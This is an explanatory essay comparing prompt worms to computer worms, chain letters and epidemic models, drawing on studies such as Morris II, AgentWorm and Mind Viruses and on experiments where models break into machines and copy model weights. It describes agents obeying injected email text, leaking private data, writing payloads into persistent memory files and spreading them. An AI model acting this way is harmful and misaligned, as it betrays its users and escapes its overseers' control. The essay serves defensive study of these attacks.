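# Prompt infections compared with computer worms and epidemics: where the analogies hold and where they fail

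## Agents, worms and epidemics: the background

A prompt worm is text that gets an AI agent to follow the instructions in it and pass it on to other agents. The name comes from the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Researchers have taken much of their other vocabulary (infection, host, immunity, reproduction number) from the study of disease. Most of what they know about prompt worms comes from simulations and closed test networks. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its internal attack-finding system had found self-replicating text, but the company had seen no effect outside simulated tool calls at that time. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, deliberately bred such texts, watched them spread among teams of agents, and judged the risk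 real but currently limited.

Comparing prompt infections to computer worms suggests different defences than comparing them to epidemics. Administrators stopped the best-known early computer worm largely by repairing software, while health authorities fight epidemics by isolating and vaccinating people.

### How an agent reads

An agent is a language model that software connects to tools, files and messages so that it can act over many steps. The model itself only takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The surrounding software turns some of that output into actions. If the model produces a correctly formatted request to send an email, the software sends the email and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

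A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output. An email assistant's context might start with a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request, the messages that need answers, and perhaps a web page or an attachment. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, describe this arrangement in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active copies. OpenClaw puts everything into one context, and every token in it influences the output, whoever wrote it. By default, OpenClaw carries out any tool call the model produces without a second authorisation.

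A context normally lasts only as long as the session. An agent that works for weeks needs longer-lasting memory, so it usually has persistent files, which are memory or configuration files that it rereads in each new session. OpenClaw has one such file for the agent's personality and values, another for its operating rules, and more for accumulated knowledge and add-on skills. The program loads them all into the system prompt at the start of a session without checking where their contents came from. The agent can also edit them.

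Developers try to mark which parts of a context are instructions and which are only material to work on, but the marks are themselves text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem to an attack on databases. For years attackers could type a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a careless website would paste it into a query and run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's input separately, so that it can never interpret the input as a command. A language model can't enforce this separation, because internally it doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions makes mistakes rarer, but David C thinks it may never be possible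 to rule them out.

Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the same problem in older telephone networks. Callers could operate the switches by whistling because control signals travelled on the same line as voices. A new signalling standard in the 1980s ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel. This fix is hard to copy for agents because their usefulness depends on reading text that mixes data with instructions and acting on it.

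### From prompt injection to prompt worm

Prompt injection is text from a third party that a model treats as an instruction although its user never gave it. The term dates from 2022. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the application. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to deal with the night's email, and an attacker's message that leads the agent to send out the user's bank statements. OpenAI classes prompt injection with phishing, as a form of social engineering. Like phishing, it works some of the time. The probability of compliance, meaning that the model follows the injected instruction, varies with the model, the wording and the setting.

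A prompt worm is a prompt injection that also gets the agent reading it to pass it on to other agents. The text that spreads, including whatever it asks for besides copying, is the payload. (Writers on computer worms often keep that word for the extra part alone.)

A made-up, harmless example shows how a prompt infection spreads. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have an assistant that answers their email. A stranger sends Ana an email that ends with a short note wishing everyone a pleasant spring and asking email assistants to add the note to their replies. Ana has only asked her assistant to deal with the morning's email. But the note enters the assistant's context along with her request, and the model complies, adding the note to its next reply, which is to Ben about a meeting. This is the first hop, where a hop is one transfer of the payload (here, the note) from an infected agent to another. Ben's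 assistant now reads the note in a message from a colleague rather than a stranger. It also complies, and its next email, to Chloe, includes the note, which is the second hop. The stranger sent only the first email, and neither Ana nor Ben wrote the note or asked for it to be included.

Ana's and Ben's assistants have a prompt infection, meaning that they have taken up the text and tend to pass it on. The term comes from *Prompt Infection* (2024), a paper on experiments with simulated populations of agents.

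The chain could have broken at many points. Ben's model might have ignored the request, or left the note out when it summarised Ana's email. Chloe might read her own mail instead of having an assistant read it. The infection may also be brief, because an assistant that starts each day with an empty context and does not reread yesterday's messages is no longer infected. But if the note includes an instruction to save it in a persistent file, and the assistant complies, the assistant will read it again every morning. The agents in *Mind Viruses* wrote the text into their memory and configuration files, where it survived when the experimenters wiped their contexts.

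### Code worms

A code worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, usually through a software flaw. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), an account of one worm outbreak, distinguishes worms from viruses. A worm runs on its own and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines, while a virus inserts itself into another program and runs only when that program does. People used the terms loosely even then, and the US Congress's audit office, writing about the same outbreak, chose "virus" because the public did (GAO, 1989).

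The outbreak was the Morris worm, which later inspired the name of Morris II, an early prompt worm that targeted email assistants. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the program on the evening of 2 November 1988. It could infect VAX and Sun-3 computers running the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and it could enter them in four ways. One was through a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail, which let a remote user send programs to run. Another was through fingerd, a utility that gives out public information about users. The worm sent fingerd more characters than the utility had room for, and the overflow let the worm run a small program of its own. The worm also guessed passwords, and it exploited settings that let computers on a local network admit each other without a password. Working from a reconstruction of the code, Seeley found in *A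 Tour of the Worm* that the worm used every machine it entered to attack more.

The first reports came at 9 p.m. By early morning the worm had infected a great many machines. It destroyed no files, but it made so many copies of itself that ordinary work slowed or stopped. Nobody knows how many machines were infected. GAO reported that the familiar figure of 6,000 came from an estimate that a tenth of the machines at MIT were infected, which someone then extended to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

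Teams at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm, and by late the next night Berkeley had posted patches for both software holes. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release. Reynolds credits the patches, because a repaired machine could not be reinfected unless a copy of the worm remained on another computer that it trusted. Disconnecting from the network also helped, and many sites had done so as soon as they noticed the trouble. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied the patches.

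News reports now also use "AI worm" for a code worm that contains a language model. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, describes one such worm, experimental malware that uses AI to make the choices a human hacker would otherwise make. That worm is a program that spreads by breaking into devices, whereas a prompt worm can spread through an email system that has no software flaw in the ordinary sense.

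### Epidemic models

An epidemic model is a set of equations for how many hosts are infected at each moment. In the simplest common one, which the biostatisticians Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, set out, each of N hosts is susceptible (S), infected and infectious (I), or recovered (R) and no longer able to catch the disease. Hosts move between the three groups at these rates:

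dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dI/dt = βSI/N − γI,  dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of infections per day that one infected host would cause if every host it met were susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The fraction S/N appears because contacts with hosts already infected or recovered cause no new infections.

The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections one infected host causes over its infectious period when all other hosts are susceptible. *Statistical Modeling for the Prediction of Infectious Disease Dissemination* breaks R0 into three factors.

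R0 = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days infectious

When R0 is exactly 1, each case leads to one new case on average. Above 1 an outbreak can grow, and below 1 it dwindles. R0 also depends on how long people stay infectious, which is easy to forget. As *Why the Spectral Radius?* points out, a highly contagious disease can have a low R0 if people recover quickly, and a weakly contagious one can have a high R0 if some people stay infectious for years.

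As an invented example, suppose an assistant infected by the email note writes to 10 other assistants a day, one recipient in ten takes up the note, and each infection lasts two days before somebody notices and deletes it. Then R0 = 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2. One infected assistant leads to 2 more, those lead to 4, and the tenth generation has 1,024. If a warning in the system prompt cuts the chance of uptake from 0.1 to 0.04, R0 falls to 0.8, and a hundred infected assistants lead to 80, then 64, then 51. A single first case would then lead to five infections on average, including itself. Without the warning, deleting the note after 0.8 days instead of two would also reduce R0 to 0.8.

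Infections cannot keep doubling in a finite network. The current reproduction number is roughly R0 × S/N, where S is the number of assistants still susceptible and N is the total, so with an R0 of 2 the number of infected assistants peaks when half are still susceptible. New infections continue for a while after the peak, and the outbreak ends when no infectious assistants remain, although some are still susceptible. If nearly all assistants are susceptible at the start, the model gives the share that never catches the note, s, as s = e^(−R0(1 − s)), or about 0.20 for an R0 of 2. In a network of 1,000 assistants, about 200 would escape infection.

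These results depend on assumptions that may not suit agents. The equations assume that every host is equally likely to meet every other. They also describe average behavior, although chance can end a small outbreak early even when R0 is above 1. Finally, they treat recovery as permanent, but an assistant whose owner has only deleted the note may be reinfected by the next email. Zhang and colleagues therefore return cleaned agents to the susceptible group. In this kind of model, the infection can persist, and with an R0 of 2 it levels off with half the hosts infected at any time.

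### What the comparisons claim

To speak of worms and infections among agents is to make, or at least to suggest, six claims.

1. Something copies itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues make this the defining property of their mind viruses: an agent that has adopted one changes its behaviour in ways that infect others. OpenAI compared its own finding to a computer worm because agents had copied the text into their emails and files.

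2. Spread follows epidemic curves. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the growth in *Prompt Infection* as logistic, the S-shaped curve of an infection that starts fast and slows as it runs out of new hosts. *Agent Smith* (2024), a study of agents that also read images, has an epidemic equation with a threshold below which infection dies out. Researchers had earlier tried such equations on the code worms Code Red and Slammer.

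3. Copies mutate and are selected. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that larger systems of agents would give virulent "strains" more opportunity to evolve. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use "mutation" for something else, an agent's first unprompted slide into forbidden behaviour, which others may then imitate. That kind of mutation starts an outbreak and involves no copying error.

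4. Hosts can become immune. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports on a "vaccine" that consists of a false memory, placed in each agent, of having handled a malicious prompt safely. Wu and colleagues build their epidemic account without assuming that an agent which has recovered stays protected.

5. A patch ends the outbreak. This is the lesson many people drew from 1988. The nearest counterpart for an agent is a retrained model, and Cross reports that OpenAI means to train future models against self-reproduction. If David C is right about prompt injection, retraining lowers the chance of transmission without closing the hole.

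6. Protecting many protects the rest. In epidemiology this is herd protection: once enough hosts are immune, a share that simple models derive from R0, an infection cannot keep going among the others. *Cowpox* (2025) applies a related idea to simulated agents, with up to 16 specially equipped ones spreading a cure through the population. The two mechanisms differ, since herd protection shields hosts that no vaccine ever reached, whereas the cure in *Cowpox* has to travel from agent to agent much as the infection does.

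## What copies itself: prompt worms, code worms and pathogens

Code worms, viruses and prompt worms all depend on a host to copy them, but they get it to do so in different ways. The table below leaves out bacteria, which divide using their own copying machinery.

| | Code worm | Virus | Prompt worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What spreads | A program | DNA or RNA in a protein coat | Text that includes a request to pass it on |
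| What makes the copies | The computer, running the worm's instructions | The cell's machinery, often with enzymes that the virus supplies | A language model, and the software that stores and sends its output |
| What the host is | A computer | A cell, and the body it belongs to | A session, a file or an agent, depending on the definition |
| How it gets in | Through a software flaw, a guessed password or an unwise setting | By binding to a molecule on the cell's surface | By entering the model's context |
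| Can the host decline? | No. A computer either has the flaw or lacks it | No, although some cells lack the molecule, and the immune system may clear the infection | Yes. The model complies with some probability |

When the Morris worm overflowed a buffer in fingerd, the utility did not check whether the request was reasonable, and the same input would have had the same effect on any identical machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this encoded logic. The designer fixes the steps of the attack in advance, and they fail when the target differs from what the designer assumed.

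An assistant built on a language model may copy a note in one run and ignore the same note in the next, because the software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. Saying that a model "declines" means only that its output leaves out the requested content.

Epidemic models include a chance of transmission per contact, and prompt worms have one too, but theirs depends on what the text means. A computer runs destructive instructions as readily as harmless ones, and a cell builds viral proteins regardless of what they will later do to the body. A model processes the request to copy together with the rest of the payload, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful payloads generally spread less well than benign ones. Deadly diseases can also spread poorly, but that is because their victims die or stay in bed.

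### Quines

Programmers call a program that outputs its own source code a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote about self-reference. This is one in the language Python:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first statement stores some text under the name s. The second replaces %r in that text with a quoted copy of the text, turns the double percent sign into a single one, and prints the result. The output is the same line, character for character. The program uses the stored text twice, once as a pattern and once as material to copy. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s that a machine could build a copy of itself by using its own description in both ways. Cells do something similar with DNA, which they read to make proteins and also copy.

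Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, define a self-replicating prompt in much the same terms. If G is a model and x is the prompt, the simplest case is

G(x) → x

meaning that the model outputs the prompt it received. Usually there is other text around the prompt, and the output contains more than the copy:

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

The sign ‖ joins pieces of text end to end, and w and y stand for any other text the model is reading. "Payload" here means only the harmful extra part.

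The prompt resembles a quine only when the model follows it; otherwise it is just text about copying. Python's rules determine what the line above prints on every run, but a model's output varies, so the arrow describes something that happens with a probability p. If p were 0.9 at every hop, an unbroken chain of ten hops would occur in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). The infection could still grow if each infected agent wrote to several others.

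In another respect, a prompt can copy itself more easily than a quine can, because the model already has the prompt in its context and can repeat it. By convention, a quine may not open its own file and print the contents, so it needs a contorted form. The prompts closest to quines are probably the adversarial strings that Papadopoulos and colleagues mention, which make a model reproduce them as soon as they enter its context. These strings spread effectively but leave the agent unable to do its work.

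Cohen and colleagues describe an ordinary prompt as code that makes a model output data, and a self-replicating prompt as code that makes it output more code. They liken this to database injection and buffer overflows, but the likeness is loose because, as David C noted, a model does not separate data from instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) extends the comparison to any prompt engineered to behave like malware. It divides such attacks into seven steps, from first access to final objective. The sixth is spreading to other systems and users. A prompt can complete several of these steps without copying itself.

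### Morris II

A payload can reach the next agent in three ways: the software stores the text and forwards it verbatim, the agent passes on a link or package, or the model rewrites the text in its own words.

Morris II, the worm that Cohen and colleagues built, targeted email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants keep past messages in a database and add the most relevant ones to the model's context when a new message arrives. An infected email could sit in the database without effect until somebody wrote about a related subject. The software would then retrieve it, the model would copy the prompt into its reply, and the reply would enter the next person's database. The researchers also built a version that hid the prompt in a picture. In that version, the assistant forwarded the message to others, according to Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection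 Worm*.

For the text version, the researchers used 50 real emails from the account of one of them, plus one infected email. They wrote the assistant themselves and ran it in a laboratory with two models, Gemini Pro and GPT-4, changing how many emails the software retrieved each time. A trial succeeded only if the reply contained an exact copy of the prompt and at least one piece of private information, such as an email address. With Gemini Pro they got these results:

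| Emails retrieved | Chance that the infected one is among them | Copying and theft both succeed | New infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | One per 10–20 emails received |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | One per 2–5 emails received |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About one per 10 emails received |

Retrieving more emails made the infected one more likely to be included but made the model less likely to copy the prompt, so the worm worked best with an intermediate number of emails. GPT-4 also copied less reliably as the number of emails grew, going from perfect copying with 5 or 10 to a 30–50% success rate with 15 or more.

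The rate of new infections is the product of the two percentages. It estimates the chance of a single hop from a single mailbox, and the researchers did not get it by counting successive infections. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that their larger, updated study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and that in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. It also qualifies the claim that Morris II is a "zero-click" worm. The recipient doesn't have to open anything, but the application must store, retrieve and process the email automatically. A later version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* renamed the worm RAGworm, after the retrieval system it relies on.

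In the text version of Morris II, both the database and the model copied the prompt. The database stored the email verbatim, but the prompt reached another mailbox only if the model wrote it out again, and Gemini Pro often failed to do so when it was given many emails. This only partly fits the account by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who say that in attacks of this type the architecture does the copying, without any need to persuade the agent.

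### Links, packages and paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues tested a worm that could travel in several forms. In one, the infected agent shares a web address. In another, it recommends an add-on from the public marketplace for OpenClaw agents. In both, the agent passes on only a pointer to the worm's text, and the next agent fetches that text from a server, which sends every agent the same words. The add-on was the most successful form and infected agents in 82% of trials, compared with 63% across all 2,250 trials.

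Epidemiologists distinguish between outbreaks that spread from person to person and outbreaks with a common source, such as a contaminated well. An infection that spreads by links is a bit of both, because agents recommend the link to one another but all get the text from one place. Whoever runs the server or marketplace can prevent new infections by this route by removing the text, but agents that had already saved it would keep it.

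Zhang and colleagues also had agents send the text itself, so a model had to write it out at every hop. The copies lost meaning along the way, which was the main reason chains of infection weakened.

An idea can spread by paraphrase even when no sentence of the original survives. In one run, Papadopoulos and colleagues set up a team of coding agents and gave one of them a system prompt about the welfare of whales and the task of spreading the idea. That agent sent the others messages about whale culture, and they replied in the same style. Soon, initially uninfected agents were writing to one another about a project to preserve whale sounds and recording it in their memory files. Because the agents did not need to copy the original system prompt, the researchers had no fixed string to search for. Instead, they had another model score each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 for signs that it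 had adopted the cause, and counted only a 3 as an infection.

### Which of these is self-replication

To be self-replicating, a text has to help cause its own copying, so that a different text in its place would not have spread, and each copy has to be able to do the same. A newsletter that a mail server sends to a thousand people isn't self-replicating, because the server would have sent any other text in its place.

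Morris II meets both conditions because its prompt caused the model to copy that prompt into its replies. Storage in the database would not be enough by itself, since the database stores every email. The marketplace add-on meets them as long as the server keeps running, because its instructions lead each infected agent to recommend it to others. A paraphrase can also meet them if it still gets the next agent to spread the idea, whereas a quine has to reproduce its exact text. Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies and noted that this gave a lower bound, since a partial copy might also work.

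The second condition is hard to test because an agent that can message all the others may infect them all by broadcast, without any recipient infecting another. Papadopoulos and colleagues so also tested a team in which the first agent could reach only a second agent, and only that second agent could reach the rest. Adoption was low, mostly because the idea failed to spread beyond the second agent, though in some trials it did. Those trials are better evidence of replication than the higher infection rates in the team where all agents could message each other.

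### What the host is

The host in a prompt infection could be the session, the file, the agent or the model, whereas with a disease it is usually obvious who is infected.

If the host is the session, the infection ends when the context does, whereas an infection hosted in a file can outlast many sessions but does nothing until an agent reads the file. Cohen and colleagues call the email version of Morris II passive because an infected mailbox does not spread the prompt further until another message leads the software to retrieve it. Ordinary computer security focuses mainly on who may write to a file, because a bad change can corrupt it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems built on language models.

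Most researchers count agents, but they look at files to decide which ones are infected. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as infected only if the text is in its core configuration file and takes effect at every new session, and the agent passes it on. An assistant that forwards a note once and then forgets it doesn't meet this definition, even though it transmitted the infection. Agents can also share files, as the coding agents in the whale experiment did, so they are less separate than human bodies.

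The model is more like a breed or species than a host. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, and it helps determine how susceptible they all are, but an infection in one agent doesn't change the model itself.

The definition of the host affects the reproduction number. Suppose an agent starts one session a day, rereads an infected file for 30 days until somebody cleans it, and infects another agent on one day in ten. If the agent is the host, it causes 30 × 0.1 = 3 new infections. If the session is the host, each infected session causes an average of 0.1 infections in other agents, and 29 of the 30 sessions are followed by another infected session of the same agent, so the reproduction number is 0.1 + 29/30, or about 1.07. In this model the two figures always fall on the same side of 1, so either one shows whether the infection can grow. But somebody who compared the 1.07 with the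 reproduction number of a human disease would badly underestimate the spread.

### Chain letters and the Good Times hoax

Chain letters and virus hoaxes also spread by getting their readers to copy them, and their readers can refuse. In this respect they resemble prompt worms more than code worms or biological viruses do.

In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) studied 33 versions of a chain letter that they had collected between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised good luck to people who sent it on and threatened those who did not. The versions had 15 different titles and 25 names for the supposed original author. To measure how closely two letters were related, the researchers compressed them together with a program made for genomes. The more text the two shared, the smaller the joint file was compared with the two compressed separately. The researchers used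 these measurements to draw a family tree. When they applied the same method to the genetic material of 18 mammals, it produced the generally accepted tree.

Much of what they found has a counterpart in genetics. The parts the letter needed to spread did not change at all, while unfamiliar names and sums of money changed most. When "lost his life" became "lost his wife" in one branch, "before his death" became "before her death", which kept the story coherent. One letter combined features from two branches, apparently because somebody had two versions at hand while typing. Selection is easy to see in such a collection, but the rate of errors is not, because a letter that lost its request for copies would have gone no further and nobody would have collected it.

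People also copied the letters in two ways, much like those of prompt worms. They photocopied a letter until it became hard to read, and then somebody retyped it, adding new mistakes. A server that sends out an infected package is like the photocopier, except that its copies do not fade. A model that writes the text out again is like the typist, but it may change the text far more, because the typists were trying to reproduce the letter, while a model may summarise the text or work it into a message about something else.

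The Good Times hoax, which spread by email from November 1994, warned people that reading any message with the subject "Good Times" would erase their hard drives. Sophos' *Good Times* records that it ended by urging readers to forward it to all their friends. *Good Times Virus Hoax Mini FAQ* (Jones, 1996) reported that nobody had ever found a copy of the supposed virus. Organizations that reportedly believed the warning included AT&T, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and NASA. CircleID's *Remembering the Good Times* (2010) quotes the writer Clay Shirky, who called the warning itself the virus and said that it worked by finding "hosts with defective parsing apparatus". The US Department of Energy's computer security team declared it a hoax on 6 December 1994, and people widely used the team's bulletin to counter it. The hoax returned the following March, with a reference to the Federal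 Communications Commission, and again in October.

Agents have made one part of the hoax less absurd, because an email assistant can delete files or send messages in response to an email it has merely read. Sophos had considered it impossible for a virus to do what the hoax described.

The comparison with hoaxes explains why a payload's wording matters and why the people or agents that pass it on may be trying to help. It is less useful for predicting speed. A person has to make some effort to forward a chain letter, and will probably recognise it the next time it arrives. An agent can forward a message within seconds without its user seeing it, and if its context has since been emptied, it will read the same message as if it were new. Agents running on the same model also differ from one another much less than human readers do. In these respects a prompt worm is closer to a code worm, which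 can spread across many identical machines without needing anyone's attention.

### Malware that plans and models that copy models

Guan and colleagues built an "AI worm" that uses a language model to choose its attacks, and released it in an isolated network of 33 hosts. The hosts included Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices, all planted with common weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network, and its longest line of descent was seven generations. It also used published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training ended.

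The Guan worm is still a code worm, because its language model serves the attacker and runs on computers that the worm has already taken over. A prompt worm uses the victim's language model. The computers that the Guan worm attacks are no more able to reject it than those attacked in 1988. Unlike the 1988 worm, it works out a strategy for each target and revises it after a failure, which Guan and colleagues call generated logic. Repairing one flaw therefore blocks only one path, and the worm can look for another.

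Anthropic's report of 12 October 2026 covered a different kind of copying, that of a model's weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the main experiments. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate test on a simplified network of eight emulated devices, a far larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole replication sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other.

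However, the experiment shows that one model can distribute another, not that a model can copy itself. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. None of the other open models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's projection that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could gain the ability to self-replicate by the end of 2026. Even then, they would be slow on cheap hardware. Anthropic estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on the Android TV boxes that the researchers used. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman compared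 such a worm to a slowly multiplying swarm of fruit flies.

Palisade Research had come closer to literal self-copying in May 2026. In its tests, a model had to break into a vulnerable computer and start a working copy there, with weights, supporting software and prompt. Qwen3.6-27B, using a single A100, a data-centre processor far more powerful than anything in a TV box, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it copied Qwen's weights rather than its own. A successful copy could then attack another computer.

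Size is a serious obstacle for this kind of worm. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. A prompt worm avoids this problem because it only has to send text to an agent that already has a model.

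## How epidemic models fared on earlier computer worms

Outbreaks of computer viruses and worms gave researchers their first chance to test epidemic equations on software. The equations described the early growth of several outbreaks well, but were worse at describing how outbreaks began, slowed down and ended. Some of the problems with applying them to prompt worms therefore also arose with earlier viruses and worms.

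### Viruses on shared disks

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM modelled the spread of viruses on a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a computer. An arrow from one computer to another means that the first could infect the second, for instance because one owner lends floppy disks to the other. The virus crosses each arrow at a rate β, and owners clean each infected computer at a rate δ, after which it can catch the virus again. If the arrows are random and each computer has k outgoing ones on average, the virus can become widespread only if

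kβ > δ

This is the usual condition that R0, here kβ/δ, must exceed 1. Suppose each user lends disks to five others, the virus crosses each link once in 100 days on average, and owners take 10 days to notice it. R0 is then 5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.5, and the virus dies out. If owners take 40 days, R0 is 2, and the virus can persist. Even then, a virus that starts on one computer has about a 50% chance of dying out early, because the first few owners may clean their machines before passing it on.

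In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White compared this kind of model with incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly, they thought, because many were below the epidemic threshold. The successful viruses spread more slowly than exponentially, which they attributed to people exchanging software mostly within small groups, where a virus soon reaches computers that are already infected. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) found that central reporting and response within an organisation worked as a defence.

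### Networks with hubs

The simple model has trouble explaining how hundreds of viruses persisted at low levels. In that model, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, so a virus that persists on one computer in a thousand must have an R0 of about 1.001. One virus might happen to be that close to the threshold of 1, but it is hard to believe that hundreds were.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, examined 814 viruses recorded by the magazine *Virus Bulletin* between February 1996 and March 2000. Many disappeared within two months. The rest had a characteristic lifetime (the time in which about 63% of the remaining strains die out) of 14 months for viruses in document macros or the boot sectors of disks, and six to nine months for those in program files. Antivirus software usually became available within days or weeks of the first report.

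Their explanation, published in 2001, was the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, most points have few links, but a few hubs have enormous numbers of them. A hub is likely to catch a virus, infect many neighbours, and catch it again from one of them after its owner has cleaned it. In a large enough network of this kind, the threshold vanishes, and a virus can persist however slowly it spreads. It may infect very few computers, though. In the network that the researchers simulated, where each point has six links on average, the infected share at low spreading rates is roughly

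ρ ≈ 2e^(−1/(3λ))

where λ is the infection rate along a link divided by the cure rate. If every point had exactly six links, a virus would need a λ of about 0.17 to survive. With hubs, a λ of 0.065 is enough to keep about 1.2% of computers infected, and a λ of 0.03 keeps about 3 in 100,000 infected.

The result depends on assumptions that other researchers questioned. In eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, the mathematical biologist Alun Lloyd objects that the model lets a cleaned computer catch the virus and spread it again. Without reinfection, a virus would eventually run out of hubs to infect. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that a network with hubs can still have a threshold if a computer's neighbours also tend to be linked to one another, as they often are in real networks.

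### Code Red

The Code Red worm picked internet addresses at random and attacked any that belonged to a web server running a flawed version of Microsoft's IIS software. It did not need disks or address books to spread. In effect, every vulnerable server was linked to every other, as the simplest epidemic models assume.

The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Its random number generator always started from the same values, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version with the same method of attack appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*. The servers' susceptibility had not changed in that week. The second version spread faster because each copy tried a different sequence of addresses.

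Moore and colleagues watched the outbreak through a network telescope, a block of internet addresses that hardly any real computers use. Ordinary users have no reason to send anything there, so most of what arrives comes from worms, other attacks or mistakes. The largest telescopes cover 1/256 of all addresses and should receive that share of a worm's random probes. A copy of Code Red sent about 11 probes a second, so such a telescope would detect it within half a minute on average.

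Stuart Staniford, a security researcher, posted a growth curve for the worm the same night. In that message, Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, called it "late night, hasty math". The fuller version by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, uses the logistic equation:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable servers the worm has infected, and K is the number of others that each infected server finds and infects per hour at the start. The equation is the SIR model without recovery. It assumes that the number of vulnerable servers is fixed, that all copies of the worm work at the same speed, and that nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. With K set to 1.8, the equation matched the probes arriving at one organisation reasonably well. It also helped to show that the worm had changed, because the first version could not have grown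 exponentially. Programmers later confirmed the change by disassembling the new version.

The curve fitted less well towards the end. The worm had a built-in instruction to stop spreading at midnight UTC, but the number of probes had already been falling for several hours, which the logistic equation does not allow. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, therefore added two effects. People were patching, cleaning and disconnecting computers, including some that the worm had not yet reached. The flood of probes was also overloading routers, which slowed the search for new victims. In their model, the number of infectious machines, I, changes as follows:

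dI/dt = β(t)SI − γI,  β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

S, N and γ are as in the SIR equations, but β here includes the factor 1/N. η sets how strongly congestion slows the worm. Another equation represents growing awareness by removing susceptible machines at a rate that rises with the number infected so far.

On Staniford's curve, the worm had infected almost all vulnerable online servers by 19:00 UTC, whereas Zou and colleagues put the share at about 60%. Both models fit the early data, so early growth alone was not enough to determine how many servers were vulnerable or how many of them the worm would reach.

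The second model's better fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues chose its parameters after the event to match the data. They acknowledged that forecasting would require a way to set them beforehand. No epidemic equation could have predicted the midnight stop or the worm's programmed return on 1 August, which people knew about from reading the code.

A model that leaves out only things that slow a worm will overestimate its spread, as Zou and colleagues concluded traditional models always do. But a model that misses a route of infection can underestimate the spread. Nimda, which appeared two months after Code Red, spread by at least five routes, including email and back doors left by another worm, according to Staniford and colleagues. A model of only one of these routes would have underestimated Nimda's spread.

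### Slammer

Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in total. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. It gives a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red, although Staniford's K of 1.8 implies about 23.

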